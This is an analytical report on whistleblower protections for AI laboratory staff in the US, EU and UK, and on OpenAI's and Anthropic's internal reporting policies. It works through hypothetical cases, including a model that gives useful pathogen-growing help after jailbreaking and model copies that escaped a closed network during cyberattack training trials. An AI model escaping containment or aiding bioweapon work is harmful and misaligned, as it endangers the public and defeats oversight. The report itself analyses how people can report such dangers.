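California's laws did not protect the hypothetical engineer whom a laboratory fired for warning a state agency that its new model could carry out cyberattacks. She would have a good claim under the federal bill because she is an employee and her test results describe a specific danger. The company would argue that the safeguards it had added were an appropriate response, but she needs only a reasonable belief that they were not. The bill does not limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal bodies, so her letter to the state probably qualifies, although a letter to the US Attorney General would be safer.

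Courts have applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government employees. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told a newspaper that too few officers were patrolling parks and roads around Washington. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be. Chambers eventually won her job back. The danger did not have to be a catastrophe, which supports Sayidali and colleagues' view that the federal test is broader than California's.

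The same factors would exclude vaguer warnings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving AI. The bill would not cover this statement because he posted it publicly, and a court might have found it too general even if he had sent it to Congress. The roundup also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Those employees would have a stronger case if the report is accurate and their warnings identified a particular danger.

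Timing could still defeat a claim. Suppose the engineer learns that her company plans to give a model unsupervised access to outside computer systems, and writes to a regulator the same day. The company could argue that it was still considering the danger and so had not failed to respond. Her claim would be stronger if she had first warned a manager in writing and waited for an answer, or could show that managers had approved the plan knowing the risk.

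She should also be careful about attaching test results. The bill protects only "lawful" acts and does not extend the federal trade secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. Calling a company's inaction an "AI violation" does not make it illegal. The ban on waivers would help her defend against a breach of contract suit, but the company might still bring a trade secret claim.

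The argument for protecting an engineer despite these uncertainties is that law often lags behind technology, and if she had to wait for a court ruling, she could not warn anyone in time. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with file sharing. Napster appeared in 1999, and courts were still deciding in 2005 whether similar later services were legal.

### The bill's progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Bill Cassidy chairs. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not bring the bill to a committee vote himself. Twenty-two organisations later wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

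The bill did not advance. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold had thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because both parties supported it enthusiastically and industry had not substantially opposed it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower terms.

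In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Senators often use it for measures they expect to be uncontroversial. Legal 500 reports the attempt without naming an objector or giving a reason, and describes the bill as still pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

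Congress has little time left to pass the whistleblower bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, mainly over limits on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends will have to start again in the next one, which convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Democrats will then control both chambers, and the whistleblower bill could still pass because it has Democratic sponsors.

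### Would federal pre-emption remove state protections?

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law (a pre-emption clause), so staff could normally use its protections alongside those of their state. Other federal proposals could take state protections away.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and limit their access to some federal funds. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to override state laws through Congress had failed amid opposition from both parties. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that "an executive order can't block states". SB 53's whistleblower sections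 therefore remain in force unless a court or Congress removes them.

Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that by June 2026 the Republican effort to quickly override state laws had lost momentum, and OpenAI was asking Congress to build on state measures. But in October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft would pre-empt some state AI laws, including SB 53, according to Lau and colleagues. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who criticised it, says it would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the pre-emption language.

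The effect on whistleblowers would depend on how Congress worded such a clause. If it overrode all of SB 53, covered employees would lose both their right to report catastrophic dangers that break no law and their anonymous reporting channel. If it overrode only the duties to publish and report, the retaliation rules could survive but protect less. For example, an employee who reported that her company had skipped a safety test promised in its framework would no longer be reporting a breach of SB 53, because state law would no longer require the company to keep that promise. She could still use section 1102.5 if the company had broken a federal duty that replaced the state one.

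A clause aimed at state AI laws would probably not affect California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 or Illinois's Whistleblower Act, because these are general employment laws that apply to employers in every industry. Section 740 could then still protect a New York engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, but an engineer in California would lose that protection.

A milder proposal would set a federal minimum. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, so that it would pre-empt only less stringent state laws. That wording would favour strong state protections, but it could be hard to apply if Congress also enacted Grassley's bill, because SB 53 is stricter than that bill in requiring an anonymous channel but weaker in protecting only reports of catastrophic danger. Congress could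 avoid disputes over which law is stricter by adding a sentence that preserves every state whistleblower right.

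## What protects staff in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

EU and British whistleblower laws apply to every industry, so staff there already had some protection before anyone legislated on AI. They differ most on dangers that break no law. British law protects reports of danger to health or safety, while the EU's common rules protect only reports of breaches of EU law, though each member state can extend that protection.

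### How the EU directive works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. It protects people who learn of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former workers and job applicants.

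Unlike SB 53, the EU directive protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, such as a red-teamer at an outside testing firm. If a laboratory cancels the testing firm's contract because of her report, that also counts as retaliation. The US Senate bill is much less clear on this point. The directive also protects colleagues who help with a report and people connected to the whistleblower, such as relatives.

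The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists, such as product safety, public health, privacy or network security. A breach includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. Whistleblowers may also report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope.

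Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give the whistleblower feedback within three months of acknowledging the report.

An employee in the EU can report directly to a public authority without first using her company's internal channel. Member states must encourage internal reporting where it would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but protection does not depend on it. Authorities have the same deadlines as companies, except that they can take six months to give feedback in justified cases.

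The directive protects her if she goes public only in one of these situations:

- she has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible;
- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

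Under the directive's text, an engineer whose company has ignored her internal report for three months must still report to an authority before going public, unless one of the other two conditions applies. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for AI staff, suggest a less strict reading, in which an unanswered internal report may be enough.

If a company punishes an employee, she has to prove only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This is easier for her than the two-step standard in SB 53, because she does not have to link her report to the company's decision.

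She is also not liable for disclosing confidential information if she had reasonable grounds to believe that this was necessary to reveal the breach. Unlike the US immunity, this protection covers trade secrets even in a public disclosure that meets the conditions above. She can still face prosecution for any crime she committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. No contract, including an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute, can waive these rights.

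An employee generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so her protection depends on how well her country has adopted it. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had passed a law to do this by July 2025. However, a 2024 review by the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several needed to improve the range of subjects their laws covered and their protection against retaliation.

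### What changed on 2 August 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies on the directive to protect whistleblowers. Its Article 87, a single sentence reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026.

For laboratory staff, the most important duties in the Act concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. She would be protected because she would be reporting a breach of Article 55.

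Those duties had applied since August 2025, so for a year staff had no clear protection for reporting breaches of the Act. The Commission confirmed that the directive would not automatically cover such reports until August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Some reports qualified for protection on other grounds. For example, an engineer could have reported a leak of users' data as a privacy breach.

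AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) went further, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the directive therefore already covered it. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which protects reports on product safety only if they concern a law listed in its annex.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection extends to risks that arise only when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. They also expect some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. An employee in such a country could argue that Article 87 applies directly, because the Act is a regulation and EU regulations do not need national legislation. However, Article 87 applies the protections of a directive, which does need national legislation, and no court is known to have settled the question.

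### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report harmful practices or violations of the Act. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language and attach documents. They can also answer questions and follow progress through a secure inbox without giving their names. But people who use the AI Office's general complaints form must identify themselves, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

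eucrim reports that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI adds that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the office on the tool's policies, so it is not an entirely independent judge, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

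Managers can sometimes guess who made an anonymous report, for example if only four people know that a safety test failed and the AI Office then asks the company about that test. The directive still protects a whistleblower whom the company later identifies, provided her report met the directive's conditions.

The AI Office accepts some reports that the directive does not cover. According to AIWI, it welcomes information on any activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who reports a danger that breaches no EU law has only her anonymity to protect her, unless national law provides more protection.

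Staff outside the EU can use the tool, but EU law does not protect them from retaliation. A Californian engineer who attached trade secrets to her report would also lack the US immunity. AIWI suggests she might gain SEC protection through a separate procedure if the company misled shareholders.

As of early December 2026, no figures on the tool's use are publicly known. The office now has the power to act on what it receives. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety, security and outside evaluations of models. An insider could tell the office whether her company's answers were complete. Help Net Security puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

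### What the code of practice adds

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The safety chapter covers whistleblowing in Measure 8.3, under which signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

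The second example would cover dangers that break no law, so it goes further than the directive. But because these are only examples, a company could claim to have a healthy risk culture without adopting either. A dismissed employee also cannot sue under the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) recommends ways to carry out the measure, but it focuses on how companies should divide responsibility for risk, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification.

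### Qualifying disclosures in Britain

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in England, Scotland and Wales. "Worker" includes employees, agency staff and trainees, but generally excludes volunteers, non-executive directors and people who are genuinely self-employed. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, reports that the Court of Appeal has also excluded job applicants outside the National Health Service. The EU directive covers all four excluded groups.

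A worker makes a "qualifying disclosure" if she reasonably believes that her information tends to show a listed type of wrongdoing and that disclosing it is in the public interest. *What someone can whistleblow about*, a guide from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, and damage to the environment. Covering up any of these also counts, and Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in April 2026.

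AI staff will seldom have trouble meeting the public interest test. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is and who is responsible. All three factors would weigh strongly in favour of staff who report a dangerous model built by a large company.

If nobody has been harmed yet, the worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. Many warnings about AI concern a small chance of a very large disaster, so they may not meet this test. A worker could argue that people are endangered as soon as they are exposed to a serious risk, even if the harm itself is improbable. That reading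 fits the ordinary meaning of "endangered", but a company would probably contest it.

### Stricter tests for outside recipients

Workers have to show more to be protected when they disclose to someone further removed from their employer. A "prescribed person" is a regulator or other body that the government has authorised to receive reports on particular subjects.

| Recipient | What the worker must show beyond a qualifying disclosure |
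|---|---|
| Employer, or a lawyer advising her | Nothing more |
| Prescribed person | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within that body's remit |
| Anyone else, such as a journalist | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have told her employer or a prescribed person already, or reasonably expect retaliation if she does, or, if no prescribed person covers the subject, reasonably expect her employer to hide the evidence |
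| Anyone else, if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious | As above, but without the final condition |

The UK rules are more generous than the EU directive in one respect, because a worker who has told only her employer may then go to the press if this is reasonable. To decide whether it is, tribunals consider whom she chose to tell, how serious the problem is and what the employer did about her first report.

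A worker can claim compensation in an employment tribunal if her employer dismisses her or treats her badly because of a protected disclosure. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) notes that an employee needs no minimum length of service to claim for dismissal, and that the usual cap on compensation does not apply. The lack of a cap especially helps workers who lose unvested equity. But a dismissal claim succeeds only if the disclosure was the only or main reason for the dismissal, a harder test than the directive's.

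A dismissed engineer can also ask for interim relief, which usually means her pay continues until the tribunal decides the case. She has seven days from dismissal to apply, so she may lose this option before she finds a lawyer.

A laboratory in Paris with 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, investigate reports and reply to them, but British employers outside regulated sectors such as finance have no general duty to do any of this.

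### Who would receive a warning about frontier AI?

Britain has over 90 prescribed persons, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), but none clearly covers the safety of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, the government body with the most relevant expertise, is not a prescribed person. The Information Commissioner covers misuse of personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online safety.

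The most suitable prescribed persons for a report about a dangerous model may be the health and safety regulators, who can receive reports about risks to the public from people's work. For office premises, that regulator is usually the local council, which is poorly equipped to assess a warning about a training run. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for subjects that another prescribed person already covers.

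The gap makes reporting harder but not impossible. A worker who contacts the AI Security Institute has to meet the same test as someone who contacts a newspaper, but she would have a much better argument that her choice was reasonable, since the institute's staff understand the subject and can keep the information confidential.

### The government's 2026 consultation

The British government's consultation on whistleblowing reform runs from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). The law has not yet changed, and Littler expects the government to respond to the consultation in 2027 (*UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*, 2026).

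Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that one question in the consultation is whether the listed types of wrongdoing cover risks from AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. A new category would help, for example, a worker who foresees an attack on the payments system that might not endanger anyone's health. It would do little about the lack of a suitable authority to report to. The government prefers an AI-assisted tool for helping workers choose among the prescribed persons to a new body that would forward reports, but neither would make the AI Security Institute a prescribed person.

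Another proposal would drop the requirement that workers who report to a prescribed person believe their information is substantially true. This could help a safety researcher whose evidence is incomplete because the company limits who can see test results. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that a lower threshold could encourage speculative allegations and burden regulators. But the researcher would still need a reasonable belief that her information tends to show wrongdoing, which already excludes guesswork.

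The government is also considering whether to:

- require employers with 50 or more staff to have whistleblowing procedures and follow up reports;
- double the time limit for interim relief to 14 days;
- protect more people, including some of the self-employed;
- pay rewards for reports of economic crime, which would not cover a warning about a dangerous model unless it also revealed something like fraud.

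On 18 November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed whistleblower protection among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

### The same training run in London and Paris

Suppose a laboratory with offices in London and Paris plans to train a model by letting thousands of copies of it practise cyberattacks on a closed network. In small trials, some copies escaped. A researcher in each office reasonably believes there is a 10% chance that the full run will disable hospital computers. The laboratory considers the risk acceptable and intends to use the model only internally, and no law forbids the run.

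The London researcher is protected when she tells her manager if a tribunal accepts that a 10% chance of disabling hospitals already endangers patients. If the tribunal requires the harm itself to be more likely than not, she has no protection, no matter whom she tells.

When her manager does nothing, she writes to the AI Security Institute. She has already told her employer, so she needs to show that she believed her information was substantially true, sought no personal gain and acted reasonably. Her trial results and the institute's expertise make her case strong. Going to a newspaper would be riskier, especially if she gave it technical details that could help an attacker.

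The Paris researcher has a weaker case under the directive, because she has to connect the danger to a breach of EU law. The AI Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. It also excludes models made solely for scientific research, an exemption that remains in the July 2026 text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). She could argue that a model used throughout the company's business is more than a research project, or that keeping it internal defeats the purpose of the Act, but both arguments are untested.

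French law protects her better. Since a reform in 2022, it has protected people who in good faith report a threat to the general interest, even if nobody has broken a law. She can tell her manager or go directly to the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority. Koivula and Koch note that the Défenseur redirects reports outside its remit to the appropriate body. Reporting to the AI Office would be riskier, because French law protects reports to EU bodies only when they concern breaches covered by the directive.

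If the company dismisses both researchers, the one in Paris has the easier claim. Once she presents evidence that she made a protected report, her employer must justify the dismissal. The researcher in London wins only if the tribunal finds that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. A third researcher, in a member state that adopted only the directive's minimum, might have no claim.

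## How do the companies' internal reporting channels work?

The law often protects an employee who reports a danger internally, but it mostly leaves the company to decide who reads the report and what happens next. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on this. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, a French laboratory, have published fragments at most.

A hypothetical case shows how the published rules work. Three weeks before a release, an engineer retests the model and finds that, after some jailbreaking, it gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The launch team is relying on an older test, which the model passed. Her manager thinks the new result is a fluke.

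### The report at OpenAI

The 12 January version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that violates the law or company policy, or endangers workplace health and safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule.

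OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, including with their managers. They can also go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance send anonymous reporters questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

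Compliance reviews the report with experts on the subject to determine whether "the right decision makers" are deciding on the basis of "sufficient information". If it concludes that they are, the matter ends. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises leadership on severe risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance makes that choice, and the policy gives the engineer no direct route to the committee.

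OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, so the reviewers do not have to decide whether the release is safe. If the launch team has seen both test results and keeps to its plan, Compliance could properly close the report even if the engineer is right about the danger.

Compliance will tell the employee who made the report when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for telling her, so the model may be on sale before she hears anything.

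### Misconduct gets a stricter process

If she alleges instead that managers deliberately hid the new result, OpenAI treats her report as an allegation of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case to a team. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved, and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy. The company may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

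An employee who reports a concern gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. If she complained of retaliation, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask whether the retaliation has continued.

The policy applies none of these steps to safety concerns, not even the conflict-of-interest check. An expert who helped approve the launch could therefore advise Compliance on whether the approval was sound. Even the 30-day deadline would be too late for a release three weeks away.

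It is not always clear which process applies. The policy lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules on testing for severe risks, as a safety concern, but it counts any violation of law, and any intentional violation of a safety policy, as misconduct. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so the same breach could be both. An engineer who thinks the company has broken the law should say so explicitly in her report, because credible allegations of lawbreaking go to an investigation team.

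One reasonable argument for separating the two is that an investigator can establish whether someone falsified a test, but not whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable. OpenAI points out that staff can disagree about safety in good faith and that evaluating such concerns takes a lot of context. That explains why safety reviews end in a judgement call, but not why they have no deadlines. The split also gives the engineer a reason to accuse her colleagues of wrongdoing, because an accusation gets a faster answer than a technical objection.

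### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The previous policy, which OpenAI (2024) published that October, was three pages long. It sent complaints about product launches to the teams responsible for those launches and offered feedback case by case. It also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the company for running its channels through the legal team, which would also defend OpenAI against a whistleblower's claim. The 2026 version is 13 pages long, gives Compliance the central role and drops the request not to investigate.

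The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The 2026 version has no such ban, although OpenAI says it will respect requests for anonymity and never retaliate. A manager who tried to find out who sent the engineer's report would clearly have broken the old policy, but under the new one he could argue that he had not yet done anything to her.

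The new policy is more explicit about reporting to outside authorities. Staff may do so without telling OpenAI, and the examples include Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. OpenAI also promises to protect agents, interns and contractors, most of whom SB 53 does not cover. However, OpenAI asks contractors to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the misconduct involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

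OpenAI does not extend the promise to disclosures to journalists or safety organisations, except in an appendix that explains when EU law may protect going public. The appendix also covers India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It omits Britain, where OpenAI has an office, and states that countries not listed have no further law that applies or adds any terms. A researcher in London could wrongly conclude that British law gives her no extra protection, when it sometimes protects disclosures to the press.

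When OpenAI (2026) published the revision, it explained that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. In July 2026 that announcement still linked to the January version, and no later version is publicly known.

### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published reporting policy is much narrower. It covers suspected non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that other, unpublished policies covered violations of law and other misconduct. As of early December 2026, no broader Anthropic policy is known to be public.

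The engineer must therefore first connect her test result to something the RSP requires. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses its models' dangers and decides whether to keep developing and deploying them. If a report relied on the older test and left out the retest, she might have a case. If no commitment covers how the launch team should handle conflicting results, this policy doesn't apply to her concern, even if the danger is serious.

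Anthropic employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside supplier of reporting systems. One employee wrote online that staff could use an earlier version of the channel from a private device, even after leaving the company, and could log in again with a random password to exchange messages. He acknowledged that if only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

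Her report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. A report about the officer goes to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who thinks the founders as a group are taking too much risk may not regard either recipient as independent. When a forum user raised this problem about the earlier version, the Anthropic employee said he would suggest adding another board member as a recipient.

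Naming an officer helps because the engineer at Anthropic knows who is responsible for acting on her report, while at OpenAI she doesn't know which experts will read it. The officer also knows the RSP well enough to recognise a breach. But he may have made the decision she is complaining about, and she would then have to accuse him personally to have someone else read her report.

Anthropic's policy, revised in February 2026, distinguishes informal outreach from a formal report and provides for quarterly updates to the board. An employee should say which she intends, so that her concern does not end as a private conversation. Under SB 53, however, a remark to her manager can be a protected disclosure even if Anthropic would call it informal.

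### A promise that Anthropic can rewrite

The usefulness of a channel for reporting breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends on the commitments in the policy, which Anthropic can change. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July, less than three years after the first version. When Anthropic removes a commitment, staff can no longer report a breach of it as non-compliance, though they could still object to the removal as a policy disagreement.

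Breaking the RSP may not break the law. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53. Anthropic describes the RSP as a statement of best practice that can go beyond legal requirements. If managers skip a test that the RSP promises but the compliance framework doesn't mention, an engineer can report it through the internal channel, but section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect her, because skipping the test doesn't violate SB 53.

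Anthropic's reporting policy describes internal reports of RSP non-compliance as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law the company had in mind and said it would ask. If Anthropic dismissed an employee for such a report, the employee could cite this statement against the company, but the statement cannot itself create statutory protection.

### The two policies and California's requirements

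| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP. Unpublished policies cover other subjects |
| Who can use it | Employees, agents, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members. AIWI thinks outside research partners may also qualify |
| Who handles a safety report | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns him |
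| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Role of the board | Compliance may escalate a concern to a board committee | Quarterly updates |

OpenAI provides the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds no commitment in the policy to monthly updates for the employee who raised the concern, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or notice to staff of their rights, all of which the Act also requires. It also finds no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders.

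AIWI notes that OpenAI commits only to an initial update within 30 days and a follow-up after a case closes. Both apply only to reports of misconduct. A warning about a catastrophic danger that involves no lawbreaking would normally count as a safety concern, and the policy sets no schedule for those. The Act requires OpenAI to give monthly updates but not to describe them in a public policy, so OpenAI may still send them in practice. But an employee who doesn't know she is owed an update won't know to complain if it doesn't arrive.

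Because OpenAI opens its anonymous line to all staff, AIWI suggests that the company may regard everyone as a covered employee under SB 53. That would help an engineer outside the safety team who happens to notice a danger. But a company can let everyone use a hotline and still argue in court that a particular employee wasn't covered.

Anthropic's quarterly updates match the frequency that SB 53 requires, but to comply they must include the reports themselves and the company's responses, not just a summary of trends. The channel's scope is harder to reconcile with SB 53. Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as specifically for potential breaches of the RSP. Its other two listed routes are an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for safety suggestions. SB 53 also requires an anonymous route for reporting catastrophic dangers that break no law and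 breaches of the Act. Anthropic may offer one under its unpublished policies, but outsiders cannot check.

### AIWI's remaining objections to OpenAI's policy

AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. AIWI's reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In January 2026, it found that the company's new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the findings, so it is unclear how many of these changes resulted from AIWI's recommendations.

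One of AIWI's objections is that OpenAI does not explain how far Compliance can act independently of the legal department, human resources and executives. A Compliance team that reports to the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) might hesitate to escalate a concern that would embarrass him. Staff can also report misconduct to Global Security Investigations, but security staff also investigate leaks, so an engineer who has shown her test results to an outsider would probably avoid that channel.

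The policy also offers no appeal if Compliance decides that the launch team has considered the engineer's result properly. She could write to a director, but OpenAI has set out no procedure for handling such a letter. AIWI suggests a direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee might then have to read many weak complaints, though OpenAI could limit appeals to severe risks.

AIWI also criticises how the policy protects staff identities. The policy promises EU staff that OpenAI will get their explicit consent before revealing their identity to anyone other than authorised personnel, unless the law requires disclosure. It gives staff elsewhere only a general promise that information stays with people who need to know it. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and planned to ask OpenAI about practices that the policy doesn't describe. OpenAI has no known public response to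 the remaining objections.

### Can staff enforce what the company promised?

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. As written, this promise protects more people and covers more subjects than SB 53, which covers lawful dangers only if they could be catastrophic. But AIWI notes that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly state that they do and the employment contract doesn't disclaim those rights. OpenAI's policy contains no such statement, and most US technology companies state in their contracts that employment is at will.

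California courts sometimes treat personnel policies as part of an implied contract. But the state's Supreme Court noted in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) that most courts do not let an implied promise override a signed at-will agreement. The court also let an employer end a job security policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). A laboratory could probably withdraw a promise not to retaliate in the same way.

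The policy can still help an employee who has a claim under a statute. If OpenAI dismissed her without following its own procedures, she could cite that as evidence that its stated reason was a pretext. But she might have trouble getting the documents, because the policy doesn't prevent OpenAI from claiming that attorney-client privilege lets it withhold discussions with its lawyers about her report.

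How an employee reports can also affect her legal position. When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects an internal warning about it only if the warning goes to someone with authority over her or to a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. OpenAI could argue that a compliance officer who only passes concerns on is neither. An employee who reports anonymously must show that the company knew or suspected that she wrote the report. A dated message to her manager would help with both problems, but she would lose her anonymity.

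An employee who reports a concern can later face an accusation, as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed did. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. OpenAI's security team suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside researcher and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so a colleague could have used the same hotline to report them.

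The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and the policy doesn't entitle anyone to one. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) includes Jasmine Wang's account that she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. The article presents the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves.

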